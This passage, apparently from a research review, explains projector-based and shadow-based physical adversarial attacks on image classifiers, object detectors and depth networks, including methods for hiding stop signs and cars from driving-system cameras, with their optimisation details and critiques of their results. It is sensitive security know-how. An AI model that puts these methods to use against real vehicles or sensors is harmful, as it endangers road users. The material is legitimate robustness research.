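### Keeping the pattern achievable

The attack starts from uniform projector light, f₀, which was set to level 140 of 255 in one test on a stop sign. The attacker can then darken a point relative to its surroundings by projecting less light on it, but the point can never be darker than it is under ambient light alone.

Let g₀ be the camera's picture under the uniform light, η a change to that picture, and δ the change to the projector's input that causes it. OPAD looks for the η that most favours the attacker's chosen label:

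$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathcal{L}(g_0+\eta,\ \ell_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|<\alpha,\quad 0\le f_0+\delta\le 1$$

Here 𝓛 measures how strongly the classifier favours the target label. The first constraint keeps the visible change small. It applies to the camera's picture, not the projector's input, because a large change in input may hardly show on dark paint. The second constraint allows only values that the projector can display, and Ω is the set of picture changes that meet it.

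OPAD enforces the second constraint by correcting the pattern after every step:

1. A standard digital attack takes one step on the camera's picture.
2. The inverse of the model gives the projector input that would produce the new picture.
3. The software clips any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. The model predicts what the camera would record with the clipped input, and the next step starts from that prediction.

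For example, suppose a point of red paint reflects 60% of red light and 10% of blue, the colours do not mix, and the projector's response is M(f) = f². The ambient light is half as strong as the projector's maximum, so it contributes 0.30 to red and 0.05 to blue. The uniform light has f = 0.5 in every channel. The digital attack requires 0.10 less red and 0.10 more blue.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
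| Camera value under uniform light | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| Value the digital attack asks for | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Projector input needed | 0.29 | 1.12 |
| Projector input after clipping | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Camera value achieved | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The projector can produce the full change in red but only three quarters of the change in blue, even at full power, because the paint absorbs most blue light. It could not have lowered red to 0.25, because the ambient light alone produces 0.30.

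Gnanasambandam and colleagues also ran a one-step digital attack without the correction on a real cardigan. The resulting pattern contained colours that the projector could not produce. They also avoid the two ends of the projector's range, because at high inputs a small change causes a large change in brightness, and at low inputs the inverse becomes unreliable.

### Why some surfaces resist

Gnanasambandam and colleagues analyse a linear classifier to find out when OPAD must fail. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. If θ is the list of weights, a change η in the pixel values moves the total by θᵀη. The attack can succeed only if some η that is in Ω and smaller than α moves the total past zero.

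A hypothetical classifier subtracts the blue value from the red value at the point of red paint above and outputs "stop sign" when the result is positive. Under uniform light, the result is 0.45 − 0.075 = 0.375. The projector can lower it only to 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, by projecting no red light and full blue, so every projected pattern fails, however visible it is. If the paint were replaced with a rough fabric that reflects 60% of red light and 40% of blue, the result would be 0.15 under uniform light and the projector could lower it to −0.30, so the attacker could change the label.

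The colours that the projector can produce at one point form a solid shape. The shape starts as a cube, because each of the three inputs runs from 0 to 1. M then changes the lengths of its sides, and V tilts and stretches it. If V is nearly singular, it almost flattens the shape, and the projector can barely make some colour changes.

The camera responds weakly to projected light where a pixel is saturated, meaning it is already at the camera's maximum. The response is also weak on shiny surfaces, which reflect much of the light in one direction like a mirror. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a bright red shirt and an apple as difficult examples. Rough fabric scatters the light widely, so the camera sees a strong response.

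They conclude from this analysis that the attack cannot be made unnoticeable. In a digital attack, the smallest sufficient change depends only on how close the picture is to the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes. With a projector, the shortest route to that boundary may lie outside Ω, in which case the attacker has to make a larger change in another direction. Diffraction and poor focus weaken the pattern further. When they attacked a real book, a weak pattern was enough to make the classifier output "comic book" and a stronger one was needed for "pretzel", but both patterns were visible.

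The analysis shows that each combination of object and target label requires a minimum change, and that optics can raise this minimum. It does not show that the minimum is always large enough to see, so the conclusion goes somewhat further than the argument. The minimum could be small if the surface responds strongly to projected light and the object is already close to the decision boundary.

### OPAD's physical tests

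In their main test, Gnanasambandam and colleagues succeeded in 31 of 64 targeted white-box attacks (48%). They projected patterns onto four objects and tried to make each one pass for a poncho, a buckler (a small shield), a whiskey jug or wool. They attacked two convolutional networks, VGG-16 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015), and measured the size of the change in two ways, which makes 16 attacks on each object.

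| Object | Successful attacks out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Cardigan | 16 |
| Basketball | 8 |
| Mug | 4 |
| Teddy bear | 3 |

The choice of network mattered much less than the object, with 17 successes out of 32 against VGG-16 and 14 against ResNet-50. The cardigan and the mug fit the theory well, since knitted fabric is rough and mugs are usually glossy. The teddy bear is harder to explain, because teddy bears are normally soft and rough too, yet the attack failed on this one more often than on the mug. Its colour may have absorbed too much of the light, or the networks may have been less likely to confuse it with the four target labels. The test used only one object of each kind, so it cannot separate these explanations.

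OPAD's attacks were targeted, meaning that the network had to give a wrong label the attacker had chosen beforehand. Extra brightness alone is therefore unlikely to explain their success. Plain white light caused most of the effect in Nichols and Jasper's experiment, but that experiment counted any fall in confidence.

A second test checked whether the detailed model improves the attack. The earlier face-recognition attack by Nguyen and colleagues used one colour correction for the whole scene, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues adapted it to attack an ordinary classifier. They used both methods to try to make VGG-16 mistake a book for each of 15 randomly chosen classes. OPAD succeeded for 10 classes and the single correction for 3, all of which were among OPAD's 10. If the two methods were equally good, the seven classes where only one succeeded would all favour the same method about once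 in 64 times. This is good evidence that the surface's response at each point matters, although it comes from only one book.

The remaining tests are demonstrations without success rates. A classifier trained on German road signs classified a real metal stop sign as a speed limit, even after the camera moved by 30 degrees. The pattern stopped working when the camera zoomed out too far. It was optimised for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800 and worked from ISO 200 to 1600, but failed at ISO 3200, where many pixels were saturated. For many of the patterns on other objects, the optimisation applied the same update to every pixel in a block, often 4 by 4 or 8 by 8, so that blur would not erase the pattern.

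### SLAP's colour model

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) designed *SLAP* to make a car's camera miss a stop sign throughout the car's approach. To do this, they needed to predict how the sign would look under projected light. They judged that a perfect model would require too many measurements, some of which an attacker could not make, so they sampled a few colours and used a small neural network to predict the rest.

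The attacker first photographs the sign without projected light. The projector then shows 27 uniform colours, one for each combination of three levels of red, green and blue. For each colour, the software takes the median of ten frames to reduce random noise from the camera's sensor. The projector shows nothing for ten frames between colours because the camera needs a few frames to adjust whenever the light changes.

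The software then groups the sign's pixels by their original colour and averages what the camera recorded for each group under each projected colour. This produces a list of triples: the original colour c_s, the projected colour c_p and the recorded colour c_o. One triple might state that a dark red under projected blue became a slightly purplish red. The network P takes the first two colours and predicts the third. It has two hidden layers, and training minimises the total absolute error:

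$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{c_s,\,c_p}\big\|P_\theta(c_s,c_p)-c_o\big\|_1$$

Lovisotto and colleagues report an error of less than 1% per colour channel at five levels of ambient light. They measured this error on the triples used for fitting, so it does not show how well the network predicts colours between the 27 samples. A close fit also does not mean that the attack will be strong. The error was smallest in the brightest room, probably because the projector hardly changed the sign's colour there and the network had less to predict.

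The fitted model also shows that an attacker can produce few colours on the sign. Nearly every colour projected onto the red part comes out as a shade of red, while the white letters and border can take on more blue.

### SLAP's optimisation

SLAP divides the pattern into a grid of 25 by 25 cells and gives each cell a single colour, which leaves 1,875 numbers to optimise. Large cells help the pattern survive at a distance, where the sign covers few of the camera's pixels. The smallest sign used in the optimisation is 25 pixels across, or about one pixel per cell.

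The optimisation minimises this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\big[J\big(f(t+m\cdot P(x,w))\big)\big]+\lambda\,\|P(x,w)-x\|_p+\text{TV}(w)$$

Here x is the picture of the sign, w the projected pattern and P(x, w) the predicted appearance of the lit sign. The operation m resizes and tilts the sign, t is a road scene around it, and f is the network under attack. The loss has three terms:

- J measures how strongly the network still recognises the stop sign. The symbol 𝔼 means that SLAP averages it over many scenes and views, which is expectation over transformation.
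- The second term measures how much the projection changes the sign's appearance, and λ sets how much this matters.
- Total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells. A row with brightness values of 0, 1, 0 and 1 has a total variation of 3, while a row with 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 has a total variation of 1. This term favours smooth patterns, which lose less to blur.

SLAP keeps w within the projector's range by changing variables instead of clipping. It optimises an unrestricted number u and sets w = tanh(u)/2 + 0.5, which always lies between 0 and 1. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the optimisation converged faster this way.

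The form of J depends on the network. A traffic-sign classifier receives a cropped picture of the sign and returns a probability for each kind of sign, so J is the probability of "stop". As J falls, the probabilities of other signs must rise, until the sign gets a wrong label. For a detector, J is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes it proposes. Suppose three boxes around the sign have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the detector reports anything above 0.4. Lowering the first to 0.2 would not hide the sign, because the detector would still report the second box. SLAP reduces the sum to lower the probabilities of all the boxes at once.

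The average covers these random changes:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 13 levels up or down, out of 255 |
| Viewing angle | 30 degrees either way, horizontally and vertically |
| Rotation | 5 degrees either way |
| Picture shape | from 4:3 to 16:9 |
| Size of the sign | 25 to 90 pixels |

Some of the variations SLAP uses reflect how detectors work. Many detectors squeeze a wide camera picture into a square, which makes the sign look narrower, so SLAP varies the shape of the picture. It also draws the sign on a post at the roadside, because detectors use the post as a clue. The optimisation creates new pictures as it runs, in 50 rounds of 600, and makes extra updates on the batches where the pattern does worst. For YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, this took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

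The brightness range is only about 5% either way, which covers a small difference in exposure but not the difference between dusk and noon, for which SLAP needs a new colour model and a new pattern. In a lecture theatre at 120 lux, the patterns made three of four networks miss the sign in more than 99% of video frames, and the rates fell as the light increased. Lovisotto and colleagues fitted the colour model with a webcam and filmed the tests with a phone, so an attacker does not need the victim's own camera to fit the model.

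### An equation or a fitted network?

Each part of OPAD's equation has a physical meaning, so if an attack fails, V and b help show whether the surface or the ambient light is responsible. OPAD can also invert the equation to correct the output of almost any digital attack. SLAP doesn't need this step because it optimises the projector's input directly, so its search covers only patterns that the projector can show.

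The models also leave out different effects. OPAD fits V and b at every pixel, so it can handle folds in a cardigan or uneven lighting. SLAP assumes that all pixels of the same original colour respond the same way anywhere on the object, which is reasonable for a flat sign with two main colours but would describe a crumpled shirt poorly. But SLAP's network can learn effects that OPAD's equation lacks, such as the camera's tone curve. It learns them from uniform colours, though, and a camera on automatic exposure may respond differently to a mixed pattern.

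Nobody has shown whether OPAD's or SLAP's model predicts colours better, since neither paper compares its method with the other. Their success rates don't answer the question because they measure different things. OPAD's 48% is the share of attacks that produced one chosen label on difficult objects, while SLAP's 99% is the share of frames in which a network failed to detect one flat sign. The methods also differ in a way unrelated to the colour model, since only SLAP averages over many viewpoints.

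Other projector attacks use more detailed models. In 2020, Huang and Ling trained a larger neural network that also learns where each projected pixel lands on the object. *VIPA* combines the two approaches by fitting a physical model of the light to photographs taken at 18 positions. The fit estimates the projector's power, brightness curve and blur, along with the surface's colour and roughness, and takes about 15 minutes for each scene.

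### Searching with the real projector

Any model of the projection process leaves something out, but an attacker can avoid the resulting errors by testing every candidate pattern on the real object. Nichols and Jasper did this in 2018, but with only five adjustable numbers. *CAPAA* (2025), another projector attack, optimises its pattern without the real equipment, on the grounds that physically projecting and capturing patterns provides no gradient and is highly inefficient even for gradient-free methods.

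In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues used real equipment to optimize a pattern with thousands of adjustable numbers. They attacked a monocular depth estimation network rather than a classifier or detector. This kind of network predicts the distance to every point in a scene from a single picture, which robots and cars can use to avoid obstacles. The attacker wants the network to report the distance to the wall behind an object, as if the object were not there.

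*Projection-Based Physical Adversarial Attack for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Daimo and Ono, 2023) describes an earlier attack of this kind, which made objects appear farther back in both simulation and real scenes. According to Kusakabe and colleagues, it did worse in real scenes because its computer-graphics simulation could not fully reproduce reflectance, ambient light and camera noise.

The newer method uses an evolution strategy, a search that improves a probability distribution instead of a single pattern. The distribution has a mean pattern and a spread for each colour value. In each generation, the computer draws about 30 patterns from it. The projector shows each one on the object, the camera photographs it, and the depth network processes the photograph. The score is the total difference between the estimated depths and those of the same scene without the object:

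$$f(\delta)=\sum_{(w,h)\in R}\big|d^{\text{est}}_{w,h}(\delta)-d^{\text{target}}_{w,h}\big|$$

R is the region of the picture that contains the object's surface. After each generation, the search moves the mean towards the patterns with the lowest scores and adjusts the spread. The attack is black-box because it uses only the network's depth estimates.

All the tests used a one-twelfth scale model room. In the most informative one, Kusakabe and colleagues optimised one pattern for a locker in simulation and another with the real projector and camera. The first pattern made the right half of the locker disappear in simulation but had much less effect when projected onto the real model. The second worked about as well in the real scene as the first had in simulation. This supports testing on real equipment over relying on a graphics simulator. The experiment did not compare the method with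 a model fitted to photographs of the object, which OPAD and SLAP use.

The presence rate measures how much of an object remains in the network's distance estimates. It is 1 if the network estimates the object's distance correctly and 0 if it gives the distance of the background instead. If a locker stands 2 metres away, the wall is 3 metres away, and the network puts the locker at 2.7 metres, the presence rate is 0.3. When the attack was tested on a locker against the small version of Depth Anything v2, a network from 2024, the rate was 0.312, so the estimates moved roughly two thirds of the way to the wall. In tests on an older network, the left half of a gas stove disappeared, as did nearly all of a sofa except an armrest that the projector had not lit. The results are for single objects from a fixed viewpoint and don't include success rates.

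The search for a pattern to attack Depth Anything v2 ran for 1,700 generations of 32 patterns, which required 54,400 photographs. *VIPA*'s equipment waits 200 milliseconds between projecting a pattern and photographing it, and at that pace the photographs would take about three hours. By comparison, OPAD needs six photographs, and SLAP's colour measurements take less than two minutes. The scene has to stay the same throughout a long search, which is easier in a model room than on a street at dusk. The finished patterns were strong and easy to see, which Kusakabe and colleagues name as the method's drawback.

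## Can a projected pattern be faint, fit curved objects and work from several viewpoints?

Most of the projected patterns described so far are easy to see. OPAD fits its pattern to one classifier and one camera position. SLAP allows for many viewpoints but assumes that the sign is flat. Other projector attacks each address one of these problems.

### Making the pattern fainter

Huang and Ling designed SPAA to fool a classifier with as small a visible change as possible. Its projector-camera model, a neural network called PCNet, has two parts. One learns where each point of the projector's image lands in the camera's picture, and the other learns what colour the camera records there. PCNet also receives a photograph of the scene under plain grey light and a mask showing where the projector's light reaches directly. The mask stops PCNet from predicting a pattern in an object's shadow, where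 the projector cannot put one.

Huang and Ling fitted PCNet separately to each scene. The projector showed 500 coloured patterns in about three minutes while the camera recorded the results, and training took another six and a half minutes. SPAA then connects PCNet to the classifier to compute how each projector pixel affects the classifier's output without projecting anything.

The search starts from uniform grey light and repeats these steps 50 times:

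1. PCNet predicts the camera's picture under the current pattern.
2. The software computes the classifier's confidence in the target label and the size of the change from the grey-lit picture.
3. If the confidence is below 0.9, or the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, the software alters the pattern to raise the confidence.
4. Otherwise, it alters the pattern to shrink the change.

SPAA keeps the pattern with the smallest change among those that fool the classifier in simulation. Huang and Ling also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two goals, fooling the classifier and keeping the change small, but this worked less well.

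The threshold in step 3 sets a minimum change rather than a maximum. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the search finds a pattern with a confidence of 0.93 and a change of 5. A digital attack could stop there, but SPAA makes the pattern stronger, because patterns that barely succeed in simulation tend to fail on the real object. When Huang and Ling adapted a digital attack for comparison, its patterns barely succeeded in simulation and no longer fooled the classifiers once projected.

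PCNet's own errors help explain why a margin is necessary. Huang and Ling measured them with ΔE, a colour difference weighted to match human vision. Identical colours have a ΔE of 0, and by convention a difference of about 1 is the smallest that a person can notice between two patches side by side. When they projected 200 colourful patterns in each scene, PCNet's predictions differed from the real photographs by 3.07 on average, which is about as much as many of SPAA's attacks changed the picture. (The errors are probably smaller for faint patterns, which stay close to the grey light.)

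The physical tests covered 13 scenes of everyday objects, about 1.5 metres from the projector and camera. In each scene, Huang and Ling ran ten targeted attacks and one untargeted attack on each of three convolutional networks, Inception-v3, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, for a total of 390 targeted attacks at each threshold. A targeted attack succeeded if the network's top label for the real photograph was the target. In a supplement, Huang and Ling also tested a version of the attack that reduces ΔE directly instead of the difference in pixel values.

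| Threshold | Shrinking pixel difference: success | Shrinking pixel difference: ΔE | Shrinking ΔE: success | Shrinking ΔE: ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 2.70 | 46% | 2.33 |
| 7 | 81% | 3.31 | 74% | 2.70 |
| 9 | 87% | 4.00 | 86% | 3.25 |
| 11 | 90% | 4.65 | 90% | 4.03 |

The pixel version succeeded more often at the three lower thresholds, but the ΔE version did better at equal visibility. At a ΔE of 2.70, the ΔE version succeeded in 74% of attacks, compared with 61% for the pixel version. Untargeted attacks were much easier. The pixel version fooled the networks in 37 of 39 attempts at the lowest threshold and in all 39 at each of the others. Its targeted attacks at the lowest threshold succeeded 42% of the time against Inception-v3 and 73% against ResNet-18.

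Huang and Ling compared SPAA with two other methods. The first attacks the photograph digitally and then uses a second network to work out what to project. It succeeded in 32% of targeted attacks with a ΔE of 2.76, so SPAA did almost twice as well at about the same visibility. The second was Nichols and Jasper's single coloured pixel, enlarged to a square of 41 by 41 projector pixels. It never produced the target label and succeeded in only 6 of 39 untargeted attacks. The square was similarly faint, with a ΔE of about 2.4, so it serves as a rough control. Its low success rate suggests that SPAA's success must come mostly from the details of its patterns.

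These results conflict mostly in wording with Gnanasambandam and colleagues' argument that optics prevent a projector attack from being unnoticeable. Huang and Ling use "stealthy" in their title to mean fainter than earlier patterns. Even their faintest setting, which reduced both ΔE and the pixel difference, had an average ΔE of 2.32, above the conventional limit of visibility. Attacks also succeeded less often as the patterns became fainter, as one would expect if optics set a minimum visibility.

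Someone walking past could still miss a measurable change, because they have no unlit copy of the object to compare it with. But ΔE here measures the difference between the attacked scene and the same scene under grey projector light, so it leaves out the effect of the grey light itself, which could be the most noticeable part in a dim room. Huang and Ling did not test their patterns on human observers, so how visible they are in practice is unknown.

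### One pattern for several classifiers

SPAA needs a separate pattern for each classifier. *CAPAA* fits one pattern to several classifiers, using PCNet and the same alternating search. For an untargeted attack, it lowers the sum of the raw scores that the classifiers give to the correct label. In a targeted attack, the real photograph often gets a label that only resembles the target, such as "hen" when the attacker wants a teddy bear to pass for a rooster. CAPAA therefore pushes the target's score well above those of similar labels.

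CAPAA also concentrates the pattern on the parts of the scene that the classifiers rely on most. It uses class activation mapping to compute an attention map for each classifier, combines the maps and multiplies every change to the pattern by the combined map. If this map is 0.9 on the teddy's face and 0.1 on the wall behind it, the same step changes the face nine times as much as the wall. This should help when the camera moves, because the object may then hide part of the lit background.

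The researchers tested ten objects with seven camera settings: the original position, 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of zoom. They computed every pattern from the original position alone. They also tested versions that only combined classifiers or only used attention, to separate the effects of the two. The table shows untargeted success averaged over four thresholds, and the colour difference at the highest threshold.

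| Method | Classifiers per pattern | Attention | Average success | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 1 | No | 64.7% | 4.63 |
| CAPAA, single classifier | 1 | Yes | 61.8% | 3.92 |
| CAPAA, no attention | 3 | No | 82.0% | 4.66 |
| CAPAA | 3 | Yes | 82.0% | 3.83 |

Attention made the patterns fainter, but all of the gain in average success rate came from combining classifiers. This is surprising, because it should be easier to design a pattern that fools one classifier than one that fools three.

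The way the researchers counted successes may explain this. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers make 210 trials at each threshold. But several of the single-classifier rates, such as 68.73%, are impossible with 210 trials and possible with 630. There would be 630 trials if the researchers tested each single-classifier pattern on all three classifiers, including the two it was not designed to fool. *CAPAA*'s description of the test implies, though, that they tested each pattern only on its own classifier. If there were 630 trials, the 17-point gain mainly shows that single-classifier patterns transfer poorly to other classifiers.

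CAPAA transferred only slightly better than SPAA to classifiers that were not used to optimise its patterns. Its untargeted success rate on four of them ranged from 29.3% on Swin Transformer to 58.2% on MobileNetV3, two to four percentage points above SPAA's. The results do not include the classifiers' error rates on the same objects with no pattern projected.

A separate test with a teddy bear included a vision transformer, ViT-Base-16, which compares patches across the whole image instead of using small local filters. From the original camera position, CAPAA fooled it 75% of the time. Across several positions, the rate was 0% at the lowest threshold and 20% at the three higher ones. The researchers acknowledge that CAPAA depends on camera position because its search uses only one position.

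### Working from new camera positions

*VIPA* (2026) aims for a single pattern that works from camera positions the attacker did not use to compute it. PCNet cannot predict these views because it learns one fixed correspondence between projector and camera pixels. VIPA replaces it with a simulator from *GS-ProCams* (2024), which represents the scene as many small, flat blobs in 3D space. Each blob has its own position, orientation, size, opacity, colour and roughness, so the simulator can compute how the lit scene would look from a new viewpoint.

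The attacker photographs the scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns. The search works much like SPAA's, but at each of 30 steps it predicts all 18 views and averages their effects on three classifiers. It keeps strengthening the pattern until every combination of view and classifier passes the confidence threshold.

The main test used five objects (an envelope, a jersey, a can of hair spray, a water jug and a wardrobe) and 20 new camera positions for each. For the envelope, the camera was 63 to 75 centimetres away and up to 57 degrees to one side. The classifiers were Inception-v3, ViT and ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network from 2023. This gives 300 trials per pattern strength, and the table averages the results over three strengths.

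| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success | ΔE, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% | 1.64 |
| VIPA, one classifier per pattern | 67.1% | 21.8% | 1.53 |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% | 1.58 |

Here, the percentages are consistent with testing each single-classifier pattern only on its own classifier, and CAPAA no longer outperforms SPAA in untargeted attacks. Combining classifiers still improved VIPA's results in both kinds of attack.

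The untargeted rates probably include some errors that the light did not cause. For each classifier, the researchers defined the correct label as the one it gave most often under grey light. If a classifier labels the envelope "envelope" from 15 positions and "wallet" from the other five, those five would count as successes even for a pattern that changed nothing. The results do not include the success rate of grey light alone, so it is unclear how much of the 74.9% to subtract. The differences between methods are more reliable, because the researchers tested every method from the same positions. Targeted success is also less likely to happen by accident.

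VIPA's targeted success rate varied widely with the object and the target label. It was 55.6% for making the jersey pass as a sweatshirt, but 17.8% for making the water jug pass as a coffeepot. Most of the target labels resembled the object, which makes the task easier. All of the methods failed to make a teddy bear pass as sunscreen. The water jug is an exception to *VIPA*'s claim of consistently fainter patterns. VIPA had the highest untargeted success rate on the jug (73.3%, against 56.7% for CAPAA), but its pattern was more visible than CAPAA's (a ΔE of 1.87, against about 1.57).

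The clearest evidence that several views help comes from a separate experiment on three new scenes, which the researchers built after dismantling the first five. They changed only the number of views used in the search and again tested from 20 new positions.

| Views in the search | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
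| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The colour difference also grew, from 1.45 to 1.62 in the untargeted attacks, so slightly stronger patterns may account for part of the gain. But such a small change in strength does not easily explain the fivefold increase in targeted success. The full method did much better on these scenes than on the original five, where it reached 74.9% and 32.0%, so the choice of objects has a large effect on the results.

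The simulator failed on some objects. A dark basketball reflected too little light for the software to recover its shape and colour accurately, and a potted plant's leaves hid one another from different positions.

### Fitting a pattern to a car

A pattern computed for a flat surface stretches and bends when it is projected onto a car. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, predict this distortion with a thin-plate spline, a warp that moves a set of points to chosen positions while bending as little as possible.

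They projected a checkerboard onto the car, photographed it and marked by hand where its corners appeared. Each corner gives a pair of matched control points, one in the projector's image and one in the photograph. For a point (x, y) in the projector's image, the spline predicts the horizontal position u in the photograph as

$$u(x,y)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_i c_i\,r_i^2\log r_i$$

Here r_i is the distance from (x, y) to control point i. The first three terms shift, scale and tilt the whole pattern, which is roughly enough for a flat surface seen from a distance. The sum adds the bending. The software chooses a and c so that every control point lands exactly on its match. A second equation of the same form gives the vertical position. If a bulge in the bodywork moves one corner six pixels to the right, the spline moves that corner by the same amount and nearby points by smoothly changing amounts.

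PCNet also includes a thin-plate spline, but learns the warp from its training photographs instead of hand-marked points. Zhou and colleagues needed a separate warp for each camera position in their training pictures because the same curve looks different from each side.

The rest of the method closely follows SLAP, except that the search lowers the detector's confidence in "car" instead of "stop sign". The attack is white-box and aims to stop the detector from detecting the car.

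Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in a lecture room on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. A 3,000-lumen projector lit the back of the car from 1.5 to 2.5 metres away, and a phone on a sliding mount filmed it from up to 20 degrees on either side. The success rate was the share of frames in which the detector reported no car. With YOLOv3, the attack worked best within 7.5 degrees of straight on and was weaker beyond that on one side, where the camera saw less of the lit surface. Success also fell as the room became brighter.

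In the published examples, the predicted pattern closely matches the real one on the car. But Zhou and colleagues did not test a pattern computed without the spline, so their results do not show how much the warp contributes to the attack.

They write that the set-up simulates an attack from 15 to 25 metres in real traffic, because the car is at one-tenth scale. This extrapolation holds for the car's size in the camera's picture, but not for the light that reaches the car. At ten times the distance, the same projector and lens spread their light over an area ten times as wide and ten times as high, so each square metre gets a hundredth as much light.

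Going by the projector's specifications, its image is about 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 1.5 metres and the narrowest zoom, so a fully white image would put at most about 3,400 lux on the model. On a full-size car 15 metres away, it would put at most about 34 lux. The dimmest room in the tests had 100 lux of ambient light. In that light, the projector could outshine the room on the model but would increase the light on a real car by only about a third.

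### What still ties these attacks to the laboratory

All four methods need the scene to stay as it was during calibration. PCNet learns one arrangement of objects under one kind of ambient light, and Huang and Ling list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of SPAA. Even a slight movement of the object misaligns VIPA's pattern, and *VIPA* reports that this often meant restarting the experiment. Zhou and colleagues expect their attack to work only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector, such as parked cars and traffic cones.

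Calibration also takes time and access to the object. VIPA takes another 30 to 45 minutes to compute a pattern after fitting its simulator, which works only for the scene in the photographs. *FF-ProCams* (2026), a study of projection displays, describes the same limitation in GS-ProCams and an earlier multi-view simulator, and puts the fitting time at tens of minutes or longer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare on an identical car somewhere else. That would help with the shape and paint, but the ambient light and the exact positions of the car and projector would still differ.

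## How does a cast shadow change what a classifier sees?

In a shadow attack, the attacker blocks part of the sunlight that falls on a road sign. Because the attack adds no light, it needs no projector and no model of how projected colours mix with paint. Only the shadow's shape, position and darkness matter. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. It argues that laser beams and projected patterns look artificial and attract attention, whereas people see shadows on signs every day.

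The attack is black-box and untargeted. The tests used two small convolutional classifiers that earlier researchers had used to study stickers on signs. LISA-CNN sorts US road signs into 16 classes, and GTSRB-CNN sorts German road signs into 43.

### Simulating the shadow

Zhong and colleagues represent the shadow as a triangle, whose three corners give six coordinates to optimise. The triangle can extend beyond the sign, but the software darkens only the part on the sign. Shapes with more corners work slightly better. In one comparison, triangles fooled GTSRB-CNN on 90.80% of images and nine-sided shapes on 97.59%. They kept the triangle because complicated shadows look unnatural and are harder to cast.

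To darken the triangle, the software converts the picture from red, green and blue values to the LAB colour space. L is lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. A runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and B from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The software then multiplies the lightness by the shadow coefficient k and leaves the other two values alone:

$$(L,\,A,\,B)\;\rightarrow\;(kL,\,A,\,B)$$

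Zhong and colleagues based this rule on 400 photographs from SBU Shadow, a dataset of pictures with labelled shadows. On average, the ratio of the value inside a shadow to the value outside it was 0.43 for L (lightness), 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B. They scaled only lightness because the two colour channels, A and B, changed little.

At k = 0.43, a point with a lightness of 80 drops to 34.4. Lightness approximates human perception, so the loss of light is larger than this suggests. The standard formula for the light a surface sends back, relative to a perfect white, is

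$$Y=\left(\frac{L+16}{116}\right)^3$$

This gives 0.567 for a lightness of 80 and 0.082 for 34.4. The shadow has removed about 86% of the light.

The colour channels are probably less stable than the ratios of 0.99 and 0.90 imply. If a shadow dims red, green and blue light equally, A and B move towards zero, and at the point in this example they would fall by almost half. This drop may not show in the ratios because of how image software stores the numbers. Elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues use a lightness threshold of 120, which makes no sense on a scale that ends at 100 but fits the common 8-bit format, where L is stretched to 255 and 128 is added to both A and B. In that format, a dull reddish surface with an A of 5 is stored as 133, and halving its redness gives about 131, a ratio of 0.98. If they did use this format, their simulated shadows are too vivid on strongly coloured signs. *Natural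 Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (2024), a study of added light, describes a related limit of the same method, which cannot reproduce the change in saturation that light causes on the red parts of a sign.

The coefficient k also varies with the light source, the sign's material, the surroundings and the camera, so Zhong and colleagues measure k on the target with a trial shadow before they compute the triangle.

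### Searching for the triangle

The attack searches for the triangle corners that give the correct label the lowest confidence. Zhong and colleagues first tried zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient by changing each corner coordinate slightly and querying the classifier again. The estimates kept jumping between very large values and almost zero. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is likely because the corners sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. Moving a corner by a tiny amount may leave every pixel unchanged, which gives a gradient of zero, while a slightly larger move can switch a whole row of pixels from lit to dark.

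They turned to particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient. The method comes from research on how flocks of birds search for food. Each particle is one candidate triangle, with a position x (its six coordinates) and a velocity v. It keeps a record of the best position it has reached, p, and the swarm shares the best position any particle has reached, g. In the usual form of the method, each step updates the velocity and then moves the particle:

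$$v \leftarrow wv + r_1(p-x) + r_2(g-x),\qquad x \leftarrow x+v$$

Here w sets how much of the old velocity is kept, and r₁ and r₂ are random weights. Suppose one corner of a triangle has a horizontal coordinate of 40 and is moving right by 4 pixels a step. Its own best position is 50 and the swarm's best is 70. With w = 0.5 and both random weights at 0.2, the new velocity is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10, so the corner moves to 50. The next query shows whether the new triangle lowers the classifier's confidence further.

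The search stops when the label changes or it runs out of steps. If it fails, it starts again with new random triangles, up to five attempts in all. Going from 10 to 100 attempts raised the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on US signs and 1.5 on German ones.

For real signs, Zhong and colleagues added expectation over transformation. They scored each triangle on the original picture and on ten copies with random changes in resolution, brightness, viewing angle, motion blur and k.

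They then ran a second search to make the classifier repeat the same wrong label across frames. A car could classify many frames and use the most common label, so an attack that produces a different wrong label in every frame might fail. The first search finds any wrong label, such as "speed limit 35" on a speed limit 25 sign, so the attacker doesn't choose which one. The second looks for the triangle that gives that label the highest average confidence across the altered copies.

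### Results on stored images

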